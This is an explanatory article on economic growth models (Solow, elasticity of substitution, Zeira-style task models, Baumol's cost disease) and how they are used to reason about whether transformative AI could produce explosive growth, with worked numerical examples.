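# Economic growth models as tools for reasoning about transformative AI

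## The parts of a growth model and the vocabulary of growth

Economic growth is the rise over time in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. Growth models are small systems of equations that trace this rise to more workers, more machines and new ideas. Economists built most of them to explain the industrial era, in which output per person in the richest countries has climbed at a fairly steady pace for about 150 years. Some economists now use the same equations to ask what would happen to output and wages if artificial intelligence (AI) took over a large part of the work people do today, including research. The equations give anything from slightly faster growth to an economy that doubles every few years, depending on a handful of assumptions, and much of the debate is about which assumptions to believe.

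### Output, capital and labour

A production function is a formula that gives output from the amounts of capital, labour and technology in use. Output, Y, is usually gross domestic product (GDP), or gross world product for the planet as a whole. Capital, K, means machines, buildings and computers. Labour, L, is the number of workers. The stock of ideas, A, stands for everything people know about how to produce things. One standard form, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, is

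Y = K^α · (A·L)^(1−α)

where α is a number between zero and one. A multiplies labour here, so better ideas work like extra workers.

If capital (K) and labor (L) both double, output (Y) doubles too. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in their survey *Economic growth under transformative AI*, illustrate this with a second Earth, which would have as many workers and machines as the first and would presumably produce as much. Doubling only the machines raises output much less, because capital has diminishing returns. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains that if an economy keeps adding machines to a fixed workforce, eventually all the workers are fully occupied and one more machine adds very little.

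If markets are competitive, the production function also determines how income is divided between labour and capital, because firms pay each input its marginal product, the output that one more unit would add. The labour share is the fraction of national income paid to workers. In the Cobb-Douglas case it equals 1 − α, whatever the quantities of K and L. Trammell and Korinek put capital's historical share in the developed world at about one third, so α is roughly 1/3. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a labour share of 60 percent for the United States today.

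### Why saving alone cannot sustain growth

The Solow model, named after the economist Robert Solow, adds one equation for how capital changes over time:

dK/dt = s·Y − δ·K

People save a fraction s of output and turn it into new capital, while a fraction δ of the existing capital wears out each year. The model's best-known result is that saving alone cannot keep an economy growing.

In a simple example, α is 1/3, A and L stay at 1, people save 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. With 8 units of capital, output is 2, the cube root of 8. Saving adds 0.4 units of capital a year and wear removes 0.4, so output stays constant. If people double their saving rate to 40 percent, investment rises to 0.8 and output starts growing at about 1.7 percent a year. But each new machine adds less output than the one before it and wears out just as fast, so growth slows. It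 is below 0.4 percent after 30 years and near 0.1 percent after 60, and output levels off at 2.83, about 41 percent above its starting point. Even if people saved everything, output would level off at 4.47, a little more than double. By comparison, steady growth of 2 percent a year multiplies output about sevenfold in a century.

Higher saving therefore raises the *level* of output but speeds up growth only temporarily. Lasting growth has to come from A. If A rises by 2 percent a year and the number of workers stays constant, the effective workforce A·L also rises by 2 percent, capital can grow at the same rate without running into diminishing returns, and output grows at 2 percent for as long as new ideas keep raising A at that rate. Economists call a state with a constant growth rate and constant income shares a balanced growth path. Solow's model takes the growth of A as given, while later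 models explain it through research.

The example assumes that saving cannot increase L. An economy can invest in more machines but not in more workers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) ties the economic importance of AI to this difference, because people can accumulate computing power in a way that they cannot accumulate human brains.

Statisticians cannot observe A directly, so they compute total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the measured quantities of capital and labour do not explain. TFP differs from labour productivity, which the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) defines as GDP per hour of work. Labour productivity can rise just because firms have bought better equipment, which analysts at the research organisation RAND call capital deepening. TFP excludes that effect. Suppose that output and capital both grow at 3 percent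 a year and the workforce at 1 percent. Capital, with a weight of one third, explains 1 percentage point of output growth, and labour, with a weight of two thirds, explains about 0.67. The remaining 1.33 points are TFP growth. In the formula above, A has the same weight as labour, so this corresponds to A growing at 2 percent a year.

### Complements and substitutes

How fast returns to capital diminish depends on how easily machines can replace people, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of one input falls by 1 percent relative to another, buyers increase the amount they buy of it, relative to the other, by σ percent. Inputs are called complements if σ is below one and substitutes if it is above one.

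Left and right shoes are the extreme case of complements, with σ equal to zero. Nobody wants more left shoes than right shoes, however cheap left shoes become. Trammell and Korinek's example of substitutes is factory-made and handmade goods. A factory-made chair does most of what a handmade one does, so many buyers switched once factories made chairs cheaply.

The elasticity also determines how income is divided among the inputs' owners. When an input becomes 1 percent more plentiful relative to the others, its relative price falls by 1/σ percent. At σ = 0.5 the price falls by 2 percent, which more than cancels the gain in quantity, so the input's owners receive a smaller share of total income. At σ = 2 the price falls by only half a percent and their share grows. Food is a poor substitute for other goods, and as it became abundant people spent a smaller part of their incomes on it. They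 spent a larger part on factory goods, which also became abundant. Likewise, if the number of machines grows while the workforce stays constant, the labour share rises when σ is below one, falls when σ is above one, and stays constant when σ is one (the Cobb-Douglas case).

A more general production function lets σ take any constant value:

Y = [a·K^ρ + (1−a)·(A·L)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where a is a weight between zero and one. Set a at 1/3 and hold A·L at 1, so that one unit of capital gives one unit of output. At σ = 0.5, no quantity of machines, however vast, can lift output above 1.5. At σ = 2 there is no ceiling, and each extra machine always adds at least one ninth of a unit of output, even when there are billions of them. The value of σ thus decides whether capital can outrun a shortage of workers, and small movements around one matter more than large movements elsewhere.

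The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ, appears to be at or below one in the present economy, according to the rewritten version of the survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023).

### The Kaldor facts

In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor identified two regularities that growth theorists have tried to reproduce ever since. Output per person grows at a roughly constant rate over the long run, and the labour share stays roughly constant. Trammell and Korinek call these the Kaldor facts. The growth rate is about 2 percent a year at the technological frontier, usually illustrated by the United States. A Solow economy on its balanced growth path has both properties.

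The facts hold only approximately. Davidson notes that growth has been smoothest in the United States, apart from the Great Depression, and less regular in England and Western Europe. The labour share has also drifted down in recent decades, with the largest declines in the industries that automated most.

They also describe a short stretch of history. In the long-run estimates that Davidson uses, growth in gross world product first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The early figures are rough, but the increase is large even with a generous allowance for error. Someone who looks only at the past 150 years will expect 2 percent growth to continue, but the rate has risen over the past ten millennia and might rise again.

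### Growth rates, levels and explosions

People are bad at judging growth rates by feel. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) suggest starting from levels, by deciding how much richer the economy will be in, say, 15 years and then working out the growth rate this implies. If output multiplies by X over T years, the annual growth rate is X^(1/T) − 1. Doubling output in 15 years takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, and increasing it tenfold takes 16.6 percent.

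| Annual growth | Years to double | Output after 15 years (today = 1) | Output after 30 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 | 17 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 | 2,620 |

These figures assume that growth jumps to the new rate immediately. Moll and Imas point out that if growth instead climbs gradually from today's 2 percent, it must be even faster in later years to reach the same level. Even small increases in the growth rate matter. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson considers a rise in annual productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent, which would leave income per person 7 percent higher after a decade.

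Every row of the table describes exponential growth, in which the rate stays constant. In accelerating growth the rate rises, for example from 2 percent in one decade to 3 percent in the next and 4 percent in the third. Trammell and Korinek use the term "Type I growth explosion" for growth whose rate rises without limit while output remains finite at every date.

Their "Type II" explosion is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, a path on which output becomes infinite at a definite date. It happens when the growth rate rises fast enough as the economy gets bigger. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to output, and output takes 20 years to double. The growth rate has then doubled too, so the next doubling takes 10 years, the one after it 5, then 2.5, and so on. These intervals add up to 40 years. Output is very large but still finite at year 39, and the equation has no finite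 solution at year 40. Trammell and Korinek say that physics rules out infinite output, and they treat such a path as a description that could hold for some time, until land, energy or another scarce input limited growth.

"Explosive growth" has two meanings in this literature: growth whose rate keeps rising, and growth above a numerical threshold. Davidson sets the threshold at 30 percent a year for gross world product, about ten times the present rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use nearly the same threshold but require output to exceed 130 percent of its highest value in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count. An economy can meet one definition without the other. Growth at a constant 30 percent would pass the threshold without accelerating, and growth that rose from 2 to 4 percent over a century would be explosive only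 in the first sense. A single burst of automation could also push growth past 30 percent for a year or two before it faded, and Erdil and Besiroglu include this among the routes they examine.

### What counts as transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI able to replace human labour so widely that it breaks the pattern of steady growth and a stable labour share. Definitions vary. Holden Karnofsky, at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used the term for AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves a lot to judgement, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) added more concrete tests. AI passes one of them if it can do, unaided and at a cost similar to that of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the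 world's wages.

The date in that test matters because people move on to new tasks over time. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an early draft of a research agenda, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal observe that machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of the tasks people did in 1800. A definition such as "AI does 80 percent of human tasks" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the list of tasks.

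Other definitions of transformative AI are based on its economic results. Ajeya Cotra used growth in gross world product of 20 to 30 percent a year. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets a lower threshold, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports as TFP growth of at least three to five times the historical average. On a balanced growth path, growth in output per person rises in the same proportion as TFP growth, so this corresponds to output per person growing by roughly 6 to 10 percent a year. AI that brought growth of 8 percent would meet this definition but fall well short of Cotra's.

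*The Economics of p(doom)* instead defines transformative AI by capability, requiring machines to do every economically valuable task better than humans. AI could meet this standard while growth stayed ordinary, if laws or costs kept the machines out of use. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses the breadth and irreversibility of the change as its criteria, and has a separate category, "narrowly transformative" AI, for upheaval confined to one domain, such as warfare or education.

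Trammell and Korinek's later version defines AI as transformative when it makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. This definition translates most directly into an equation: in the production function above, σ between capital and labour has risen above one. It specifies the cause but not the size of the effect.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is the path a model produces from stated assumptions. A forecast adds a claim about how likely that path is. Korinek, Jones and colleagues present scenarios for 2030 that range from modest to extreme. They attach no probabilities to them and say their purpose is to make the consequences of different assumptions comparable. Similarly, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that they asked contributors to a 2025 National Bureau of Economic Research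 conference to assume that very powerful AI exists and to reason from there. Erdil and Besiroglu, by contrast, forecast about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

In the post that presented the work on Open Philanthropy's website, Davidson gave at least a 10 percent chance of explosive growth driven by AI this century. That figure is the product of a more than 30 percent chance that human-level AI arrives in time and a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth follows if it does. Growth models inform only the second probability. In practice, the distinction between modeling and forecasting is not always clear. Moll and Imas write that they "are not making a forecast", yet they call growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely, and they have bet money that American output per person will grow by less than 15 percent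 in every year through 2033.

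## Growth when machines can replace workers throughout production

In the Solow model, growth from saving runs out because people can build more machines but not more workers. Suppose that a machine can do anything a worker does. If one worker produces b units of output a year and one machine produces a units, total output is just the sum:

Y = a·K + b·L

The letter a, which stood for a weight in the earlier production function, from here on stands for the productivity of a machine. Capital and labour are now perfect substitutes, so σ is infinite. It takes one unit of output to make one unit of capital, so a is also the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year.

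### Machines that build machines

Putting this production function into Solow's equation for capital gives

dK/dt = (s·a − δ)·K + s·b·L

The second term, saving out of what workers produce, stays constant, while the first grows with the number of machines. If s·a is larger than δ, capital and output eventually grow at the rate s·a − δ for as long as the equation holds, even without new ideas, and the labour share falls towards zero. With saving of 20 percent, wear of 5 percent and a equal to 1, output eventually grows 15 percent a year, doubling about every five years. If a is 0.25 instead, saving out of the machines' output is just enough to replace the machines that wear out, and the growth rate falls towards zero.

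Growth can continue without perfect substitution. Whenever σ is above one, the output added by an extra machine stays above some minimum, but growth lasts only if that minimum is high enough. In the earlier example with σ = 2, each extra machine added at least one ninth of a unit of output. If people saved 20 percent of that, they would gain 2.2 percent in new capital a year and lose 5 percent to wear, so growth would still stop. They would have to save more than 45 percent to keep it going.

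If technology also improves, growth is faster than exponential. If a starts at 1 and rises by 1 percent a year, the growth rate climbs from 15 percent to about 28 percent after 50 years and 35 percent after 70, which is a Type I explosion. Trammell and Korinek expect firms to concentrate on raising a rather than b once machines are plentiful, because labour no longer limits output. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) adds a feedback loop in which production generates data that let machines take over more work. In its model, data and capital together send output to infinity in finite time, though neither does so alone.

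### The price at which robots pay

Whether anyone would build machines that can replace workers depends on what the machines cost compared with workers. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), investors build no human-like machines while computers are expensive, because a computer earns more doing ordinary computing than it would as a worker. The two returns converge as wages rise with output per person and computer prices fall, and investors start building the machines when the returns are equal.

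Trammell and Korinek show that rising wages are enough even if robots never get cheaper. They let people use capital in two forms:

Y = A·(z·K)^α · (L + θ·(1−z)·K)^(1−α)

A share z of the capital is ordinary equipment and the rest is robots. A unit of capital in robot form does the work of θ people, so a robot that replaces one worker costs 1/θ. (A multiplies everything here, so its growth is TFP growth.) The first robot pays when a unit of capital earns more as a robot than as equipment, which happens once

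K/L > (1/θ) · α/(1−α)

With α at one third, robots are worth building once capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot. Erdil and Besiroglu put the American capital stock at $70 trillion and the labour force at 165 million, or about $424,000 per worker. By this formula, a robot that could do everything an American worker does would be worth building today at any price below about $850,000. If capital per worker grows at 2 percent a year, a robot costing ten times that much would be worth building in about 116 years.

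Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines able to do all work are possible at *some* cost, an economy with rising wages will eventually build them. This conclusion depends on wages continuing to rise until then, and it doesn't tell us when that will happen or how fast the economy will grow afterwards. Once the economy starts building these machines, their equation reduces to the form a·K + b·L, where a is higher if the machines are cheaper. The table uses the American figures above, with output of $29 trillion, 5 percent depreciation and fixed technology.

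| Cost of a robot that replaces one worker | a | Long-run growth, 20% saving | Long-run growth, 50% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $850,000 | 0.14 | none | 2% |
| $300,000 | 0.28 | 0.5% | 9% |
| $100,000 | 0.57 | 6.5% | 24% |
| $30,000 | 1.28 | 21% | 59% |

Robots that are barely worth building would hardly change growth at first, although improving technology would raise *a* over the following decades. Explosive growth of 30 percent a year, continuously compounded, would require robots that cost far less than the threshold price or a lot of saving, and probably both.

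Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated the speed of replication from industrial data instead. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used American input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and figures on the equipment each industry needs. Binder used these data to calculate which mix of industries reproduces itself fastest if it reinvests everything. In the technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, this economy doubles in 1.2 years with $30,000 robots and today's operating hours. Its growth rate is about half what the simple formula gives for full reinvestment. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, doubling takes 2.1 years, a larger effect than the later article suggests when it says such an increase would not matter significantly.

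These speeds apply to an economy already made up of machine-tool plants, metalworks and construction firms. Binder expects the first doubling from today's starting point to take several years. Commenters on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspected that the long lead times of advanced chip factories would delay everything. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the physical capital required, but had not examined that bottleneck in detail.

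Binder also measures physical output rather than GDP, and the two can differ greatly. Trammell and Korinek consider a case where machines replace workers only in making other machines, while consumer goods are still made with capital and labour under a Cobb-Douglas production function. Consumption then grows at α times the growth rate of capital. If α is one third and the stock of machines grows by 15 percent a year, consumption grows by 5 percent a year, and the labour share in consumer goods stays constant. If σ in consumer goods is below one, labour limits consumption however many machines there are.

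### Would people stop saving?

The growth rate s·a − δ depends on saving, and people who expect to be much richer might save less. The standard way to handle this is to ask when an investor would be content with a given plan. Let r be the return on capital, p the investor's impatience, and η a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The investor's consumption then grows at the rate

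(r − p)/η

Take p as 1 percent and η as 2. A return of 5 percent then gives growth of 2 percent, much like today, and a return of 21 percent gives 10 percent. People consume part of the gain early, but the high return still leads them to save a lot. If a keeps rising, r rises with it, and growth accelerates for any fixed η, however large. Trammell and Korinek find that, with a long-lived investor, growth avoids accelerating only if η itself rises without limit, and quickly enough, as consumption grows.

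For satiation to stop growth, people would have to lose interest in having more. One reader of Binder's post raised this objection by asking who would be buying a car every other day. Others answered that rival states could spend any amount on weapons. Binder's own answer is that satiation would have to be nearly universal, because those who kept investing would soon own most of the capital. If two countries start equal, with machines that can grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. Milder restraint would only slow growth. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would still double every 20 months.

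A more serious worry is that the savers lose their income. If young workers save from their wages while the old spend down their capital, automation that cuts wages also cuts the saving that pays for more automation. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) call the point at which this stops mattering "breakaway". It occurs when saving from machine income alone is enough to replace worn-out capital and fund the next step of automation. In the simple model here, where automation is already complete, the condition is that s·a exceeds δ when s counts only the saving of capital owners.

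An economy can reach breakaway while people still do some of the work, or it can automate nearly everything and still depend on workers' savings. Edhan and Hellman assume a fixed saving rate for each kind of income, so their result does not show how owners would behave. People who live mainly off capital now save more of their income than people who live off wages, which is mildly reassuring.

### A factor that nobody can make

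Everything so far assumes that K and L are the only inputs. Land is a third, and no amount of investment makes more of it. Once machines can do all the work, production with a fixed amount of land, W, looks like this:

Y = A·K^α · W^(1−α)

Here α is capital's share of income and 1 − α is the share of land. When each input grows by some percentage, output grows by that percentage times the input's share, so output growth equals TFP growth plus α times capital growth. On a steady path capital grows as fast as output, because people build it out of output. Writing g for that common rate,

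g = (TFP growth) + α·g, which gives g = (TFP growth)/(1 − α)

The division accounts for reinvestment. One percent more TFP yields 1 percent more output, which pays for 1 percent more capital, which yields another α percent of output, and so on. With TFP growth of 1 percent and a capital share of 33 percent, output grows about 1.5 percent a year. That is roughly today's situation, with a constant workforce as the fixed factor. If machines take over labour's share and land keeps 5 percent, capital's share is 95 percent and growth is 20 percent a year. At this level, small changes in capital's share have a large effect on growth. A share of 90 percent gives 10 percent growth, and a share of 99 percent gives 100 percent.

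With fixed land, growth therefore approaches a constant rate instead of accelerating indefinitely, though that rate could be very high. The formula gives the rate but not how soon the economy gets there. If a unit of capital initially yields 0.4 units of output and people save 20 percent, growth starts near 4 percent and reaches about 7 percent after 50 years and 11 percent after a century. Growth would rise faster with more saving or more productive machines.

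The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that models like a·K depend on capital's exponent being exactly one. If it is even slightly lower, diminishing returns eventually bring growth to a halt unless there are new ideas. That is correct, but the slowdown can take a very long time. In the Solow example of the previous section, with α at one third and technology fixed, output levelled off at 2. With α at 0.95 and all else equal, it levels off at about 275 billion. Starting from one unit of capital, output grows at 14 percent a year at first and still at nearly 7 percent a century later.

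Hanson's growth figures come from the same arithmetic. His exponents are 0.25 for labour, 0.02 for computers and 0.5 for other capital. They add up to 0.77, so the remaining 0.23 acts like a fixed factor. He assumes that computer prices halve every two years, general technology improves by 1 percent a year and population grows by 1.5 percent a year. Under these assumptions, world output grows at 4.3 percent a year before machines take over labour's role and at 45 percent afterwards.

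Most of that jump comes from the falling price of computers. If their price stayed constant, the same formula would give 4.3 percent growth with machine workers (1 percent divided by 0.23). Hanson considered fixed rates of technical progress the cautious assumption. When he let technology improve with production experience, lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, there was no steady growth rate.

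### Energy and materials

Trammell and Korinek give reasons to doubt the common objection that the planet will run short of energy or minerals long before any of this happens. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, and that share is not noticeably rising. Sunlight delivers energy to the earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. The "rare-earth" metals in electronics are present throughout the earth's crust in low concentrations, so people can extract more of them by using more energy.

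If each unit of output kept using as much energy as it does now, the 5,000-fold margin in sunlight would allow about 12 doublings of output. That is a very large expansion, but growth would use up the margin in 47 years at 20 percent a year, and in only six or seven years at Binder's fastest rates.

The low income share is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a resource can have a low share today and still be hard to replace. The land formula sets σ between land and everything else to one, so land's share never changes. If σ is below one, the share rises as machines multiply, and output has a ceiling. For a resource in fixed supply that earns 5 percent of income today, σ = 0.5 means that output can never exceed 20 times its present level, and that a tenfold increase in all other inputs raises the resource's share to about 34 percent. At σ = 0.8, the ceiling is 160,000 times the present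 level. Trammell and Korinek note that estimates of σ for energy are often well below one over short periods and rise considerably over longer ones. They infer that resources may have stayed cheap only because people kept finding ways to use less of them.

The objection succeeds if resources remain hard to replace as machines multiply, and if resource-saving technology fails to keep pace. To prevent explosive growth rather than just end it, the shortage must also arrive early, since even a 20-fold ceiling leaves room for four doublings.

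Binder's tables suggest that oil would run short before metals. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, and realistic declines in the quality of metal ores barely affect the result, but building enough capital for a fourfold larger economy would use up most oil reserves. In one set of calculations, with factories running around the clock, replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 17, and replacing them with solar power and four hours of battery storage lengthens it to 18. A reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little, and Binder agreed.

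Human labour can also be the scarce factor if only people can do some jobs, for instance because customers value being served by a real person. When Hanson gave human labour an exponent of 0.05 in his model, the economy doubled every 27 months instead of every 18.

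## Automating work one task at a time

Most machines take over only some of a worker's tasks, and a robot that can do all of them is an extreme case. A combine harvester threshes grain, for example, but a farmer still decides when to harvest. A task model represents this by dividing production into many tasks, and firms use labour or capital for each, whichever is cheaper.

### Zeira's model

Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, developed an influential early version. In its simplest form, which Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) set out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, output is

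Y = A · X₁^α₁ · X₂^α₂ · … · Xₙ^αₙ

Each X is the amount of one task that gets done, and the exponents, which add up to one, measure how important the tasks are. One unit of labour does one unit of a task. Once a task can be automated, one unit of capital does one unit of it instead. If firms divide their labour and capital among the tasks in the best way, the formula reduces to the Cobb-Douglas form, Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), apart from a constant. α is the sum of the automated tasks' exponents, so it rises as automation spreads.

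Long-run growth in output per person is then TFP growth divided by 1 − α, the same reinvestment formula as in the case of fixed land. Raising α, the automated share of the work, from one third to two thirds therefore doubles growth. Capital's share of income also rises with α. Automation has been under way since the Industrial Revolution, so both should have risen, contrary to the Kaldor facts. Later task models try to resolve this conflict.

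### Which tasks go to machines

Firms compare what they get for their money. A machine takes over a task when

(machine's output)/(machine's cost) ≥ (worker's output)/(wage)

Suppose a clerk processes 60 forms an hour for $30, and a machine processes 25 an hour for $10. The clerk is faster, but the machine processes 2.5 forms per dollar and the clerk only 2, so an employer would use the machine. At a wage of $20, the clerk would process 3 forms per dollar and keep the job. In Zeira's model, labour-saving inventions therefore spread only in countries with high productivity, where wages are high, and so widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

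If machines improve gradually, firms switch a task from workers to machines when the two cost the same. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, show that the switch itself then adds nothing to total factor productivity (TFP). The gain comes later, because the machines now doing the task improve faster than people do.

### Displacement and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) separates several effects of technology on the demand for labour. Automation has a displacement effect, because capital takes over tasks that people used to do. It also has a productivity effect, because cheaper production lets the economy produce more, and firms then need more of the work that people still do. The two effects can differ greatly in size. A machine that is barely cheaper than a worker displaces as much labour as one that costs a tenth as much, but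 it raises productivity very little.

New tasks counteract automation. Nobody repaired computers or filled in spreadsheets a century ago. When people are better than machines at a new task, the task raises both the demand for labour and the labour share, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. If new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones, the automated fraction, the growth rate and the capital share all stay constant. That would reconcile Zeira's model with the Kaldor facts.

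According to an article from BBVA OpenMind, the stable capital share then depends entirely on a continuing supply of new labour-intensive tasks. Automation gives firms some incentive to invent these tasks because it makes labour cheaper, but it doesn't guarantee that they will invent enough to keep the share stable. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of employment in recent decades to faster displacement of workers by automation, weaker reinstatement of workers through new tasks, and slower productivity growth. AI could also weaken the effect of new tasks on labour's share if it could do them from the start.

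### Weak links

Aghion and his co-authors explain the Kaldor facts differently. Zeira's formula sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, to one. They assume that it is below one, which makes the tasks complements. If firms have automated a fraction β of the tasks, and all tasks are alike, output is

Y = A·[β·(K/β)^ρ + (1−β)·(L/(1−β))^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K/β is the amount of capital on each automated task, and L/(1−β) is the amount of labour on each remaining one. The table gives an example with σ = 0.5 and A = L = 1.

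| | Tasks automated | Capital | Output | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 4 | 3.2 | 20% |
| Unlimited machines, same tasks | 50% | unlimited | 4 | 0% |
| More tasks automated, same machines | 60% | 4 | 4 | 36% |
| More tasks automated, more machines | 60% | 9 | 5 | 20% |

An unlimited supply of machines for the tasks already automated raises output by only a quarter. Automating another tenth of the tasks, with no new machines, raises output by the same amount. This works because each automated task initially has 8 units of capital, while each human task has only 2 units of labour. If each human task had more labour than each automated task had capital, automating more tasks would lower output.

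The human tasks in this economy are weak links, essential tasks that improve slowly and so limit total output. Jones (2026) gives computers as an example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. People have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

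Jones and Tonetti point out that weak links can also make new tasks reduce output. If every task is essential, each new one is another possible bottleneck. With identical tasks, a σ of 0.5 and a fixed workforce, 10 percent more tasks would cut output by 17 percent. Jones and Tonetti therefore keep the set of tasks fixed and let people invent new procedures for them. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

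### Baumol's cost disease

The last two rows of the example show two opposing forces. Automating more tasks raises capital's share of income from 20 to 36 percent. Building more machines then lowers it back to 20 percent, because the automated tasks become so cheap that people spend a smaller part of their income on them.

In 1967, the economist William Baumol described a pattern now known as Baumol's cost disease. Industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of GDP, while services that improve slowly tend to take up a larger share. Growth is therefore limited by the essential work that is hard to improve, however well the economy does everything else.

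Aghion and colleagues show how this can produce steady growth. Suppose that firms automate 1 percent of the remaining human tasks every year. The same workforce then concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks. At σ = 0.5, halving the number of human tasks has the same effect as quadrupling the workforce, since each task gets twice as much labour and there are half as many bottlenecks. In general, if a fraction θ of the remaining tasks is automated each year, the effective workforce grows at the rate

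θ/(1 − σ)

which is 2 percent here. (The letter θ stood for the work a robot could do in the previous section.) In the long run output also grows at 2 percent, even though A is constant and nobody gets better at any task. With saving of 20 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, capital's share levels off at 35 percent. After 230 years people do only a tenth of the tasks they started with, but labour's share never falls below 65 percent, because the remaining tasks are scarce and essential.

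Growth is steady only because the pace of automation is steady. If firms automated 3 percent of the remaining tasks a year, long-run growth would be 6 percent and capital's share 55 percent. If they automated more than 7.5 percent a year, the economy could no longer build machines fast enough for all the newly automated tasks. Capital would become the scarce input, its share would approach 100 percent, and growth would reach a limit of 15 percent, the same rate as in the earlier economy where machines did everything.

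In reviews published in The Unjournal's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Trammell praises the model as an "elegant, tractable, and intuitive reconciliation" of automation with the historical facts, while Benzell objects that its constant saving rate "isn't well grounded". In the example above, the saving rate matters more for how income is divided than for growth. If people saved 10 percent instead of 20, output would still grow at 2 percent in the long run, but capital's share of income would be 70 percent.

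More basically, the result holds only as the automated fraction approaches 100 percent. Jones (2025), in slides also titled *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, says it is unclear whether the result applies to the United States or other modern economies today. The result also requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. When Aghion and colleagues also let technology improve by 2 percent a year and timed automation to keep the capital share constant, growth accelerated.

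In a model by Benjamin Jones and Liu, growth can be balanced well before full automation, with a steady growth rate and stable income shares, provided that the fraction of tasks automated and the quality of machines rise at the same rate. But the automated fraction cannot exceed 100 percent, and if machines keep improving once it nears that limit, capital's share of income falls towards zero.

### Infinite productivity in some tasks

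We can measure the strength of weak links by asking what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at a group of tasks and nothing else changed. From here on, s is the share of total costs that goes to those tasks, not the saving rate.

In the task formula, this cost share is also the group's share of the sum inside the brackets. Because ρ is negative when σ is below one, the group's term shrinks to zero as its output goes to infinity. The sum falls to 1 − s of its old value, and raising it to the power 1/ρ gives

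(new output)/(old output) = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. At σ = 0.5, making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. Labour earns about two thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one third. Making all cognitive work infinitely productive would then raise output by 19 percent at σ = 0.3 and by 50 percent at σ = 0.5. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) gives the 19 percent figure for AI that replaces half of all economic inputs, but for a share of one half the formula gives 35 percent at σ = 0.3.

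The assumption that nothing else changed matters a great deal, because it leaves the displaced workers idle. Suppose instead that they all move into the remaining human jobs and do them as well as the people already there, doubling the labour in those jobs. Suppose also that people later invest enough of the extra income to restore the old ratio of capital to output. The table shows new output as a multiple of old output.

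| Infinitely productive tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (one third of costs) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Cognitive work, with workers moving to other jobs | 1.48 | 2 | 4.7 |
| Cognitive work, with workers moving and capital catching up | 2.7 | 4 | 16 |

The last two rows are optimistic, since many office workers would make poor electricians or nurses, at least at first. But even at σ = 0.3, the long-run gain could be far larger than 19 percent. Spread over 30 years, a 2.7-fold increase would add about 3.4 percentage points to annual growth. That would be a very large change by historical standards, though well short of explosive growth at 30 percent a year.

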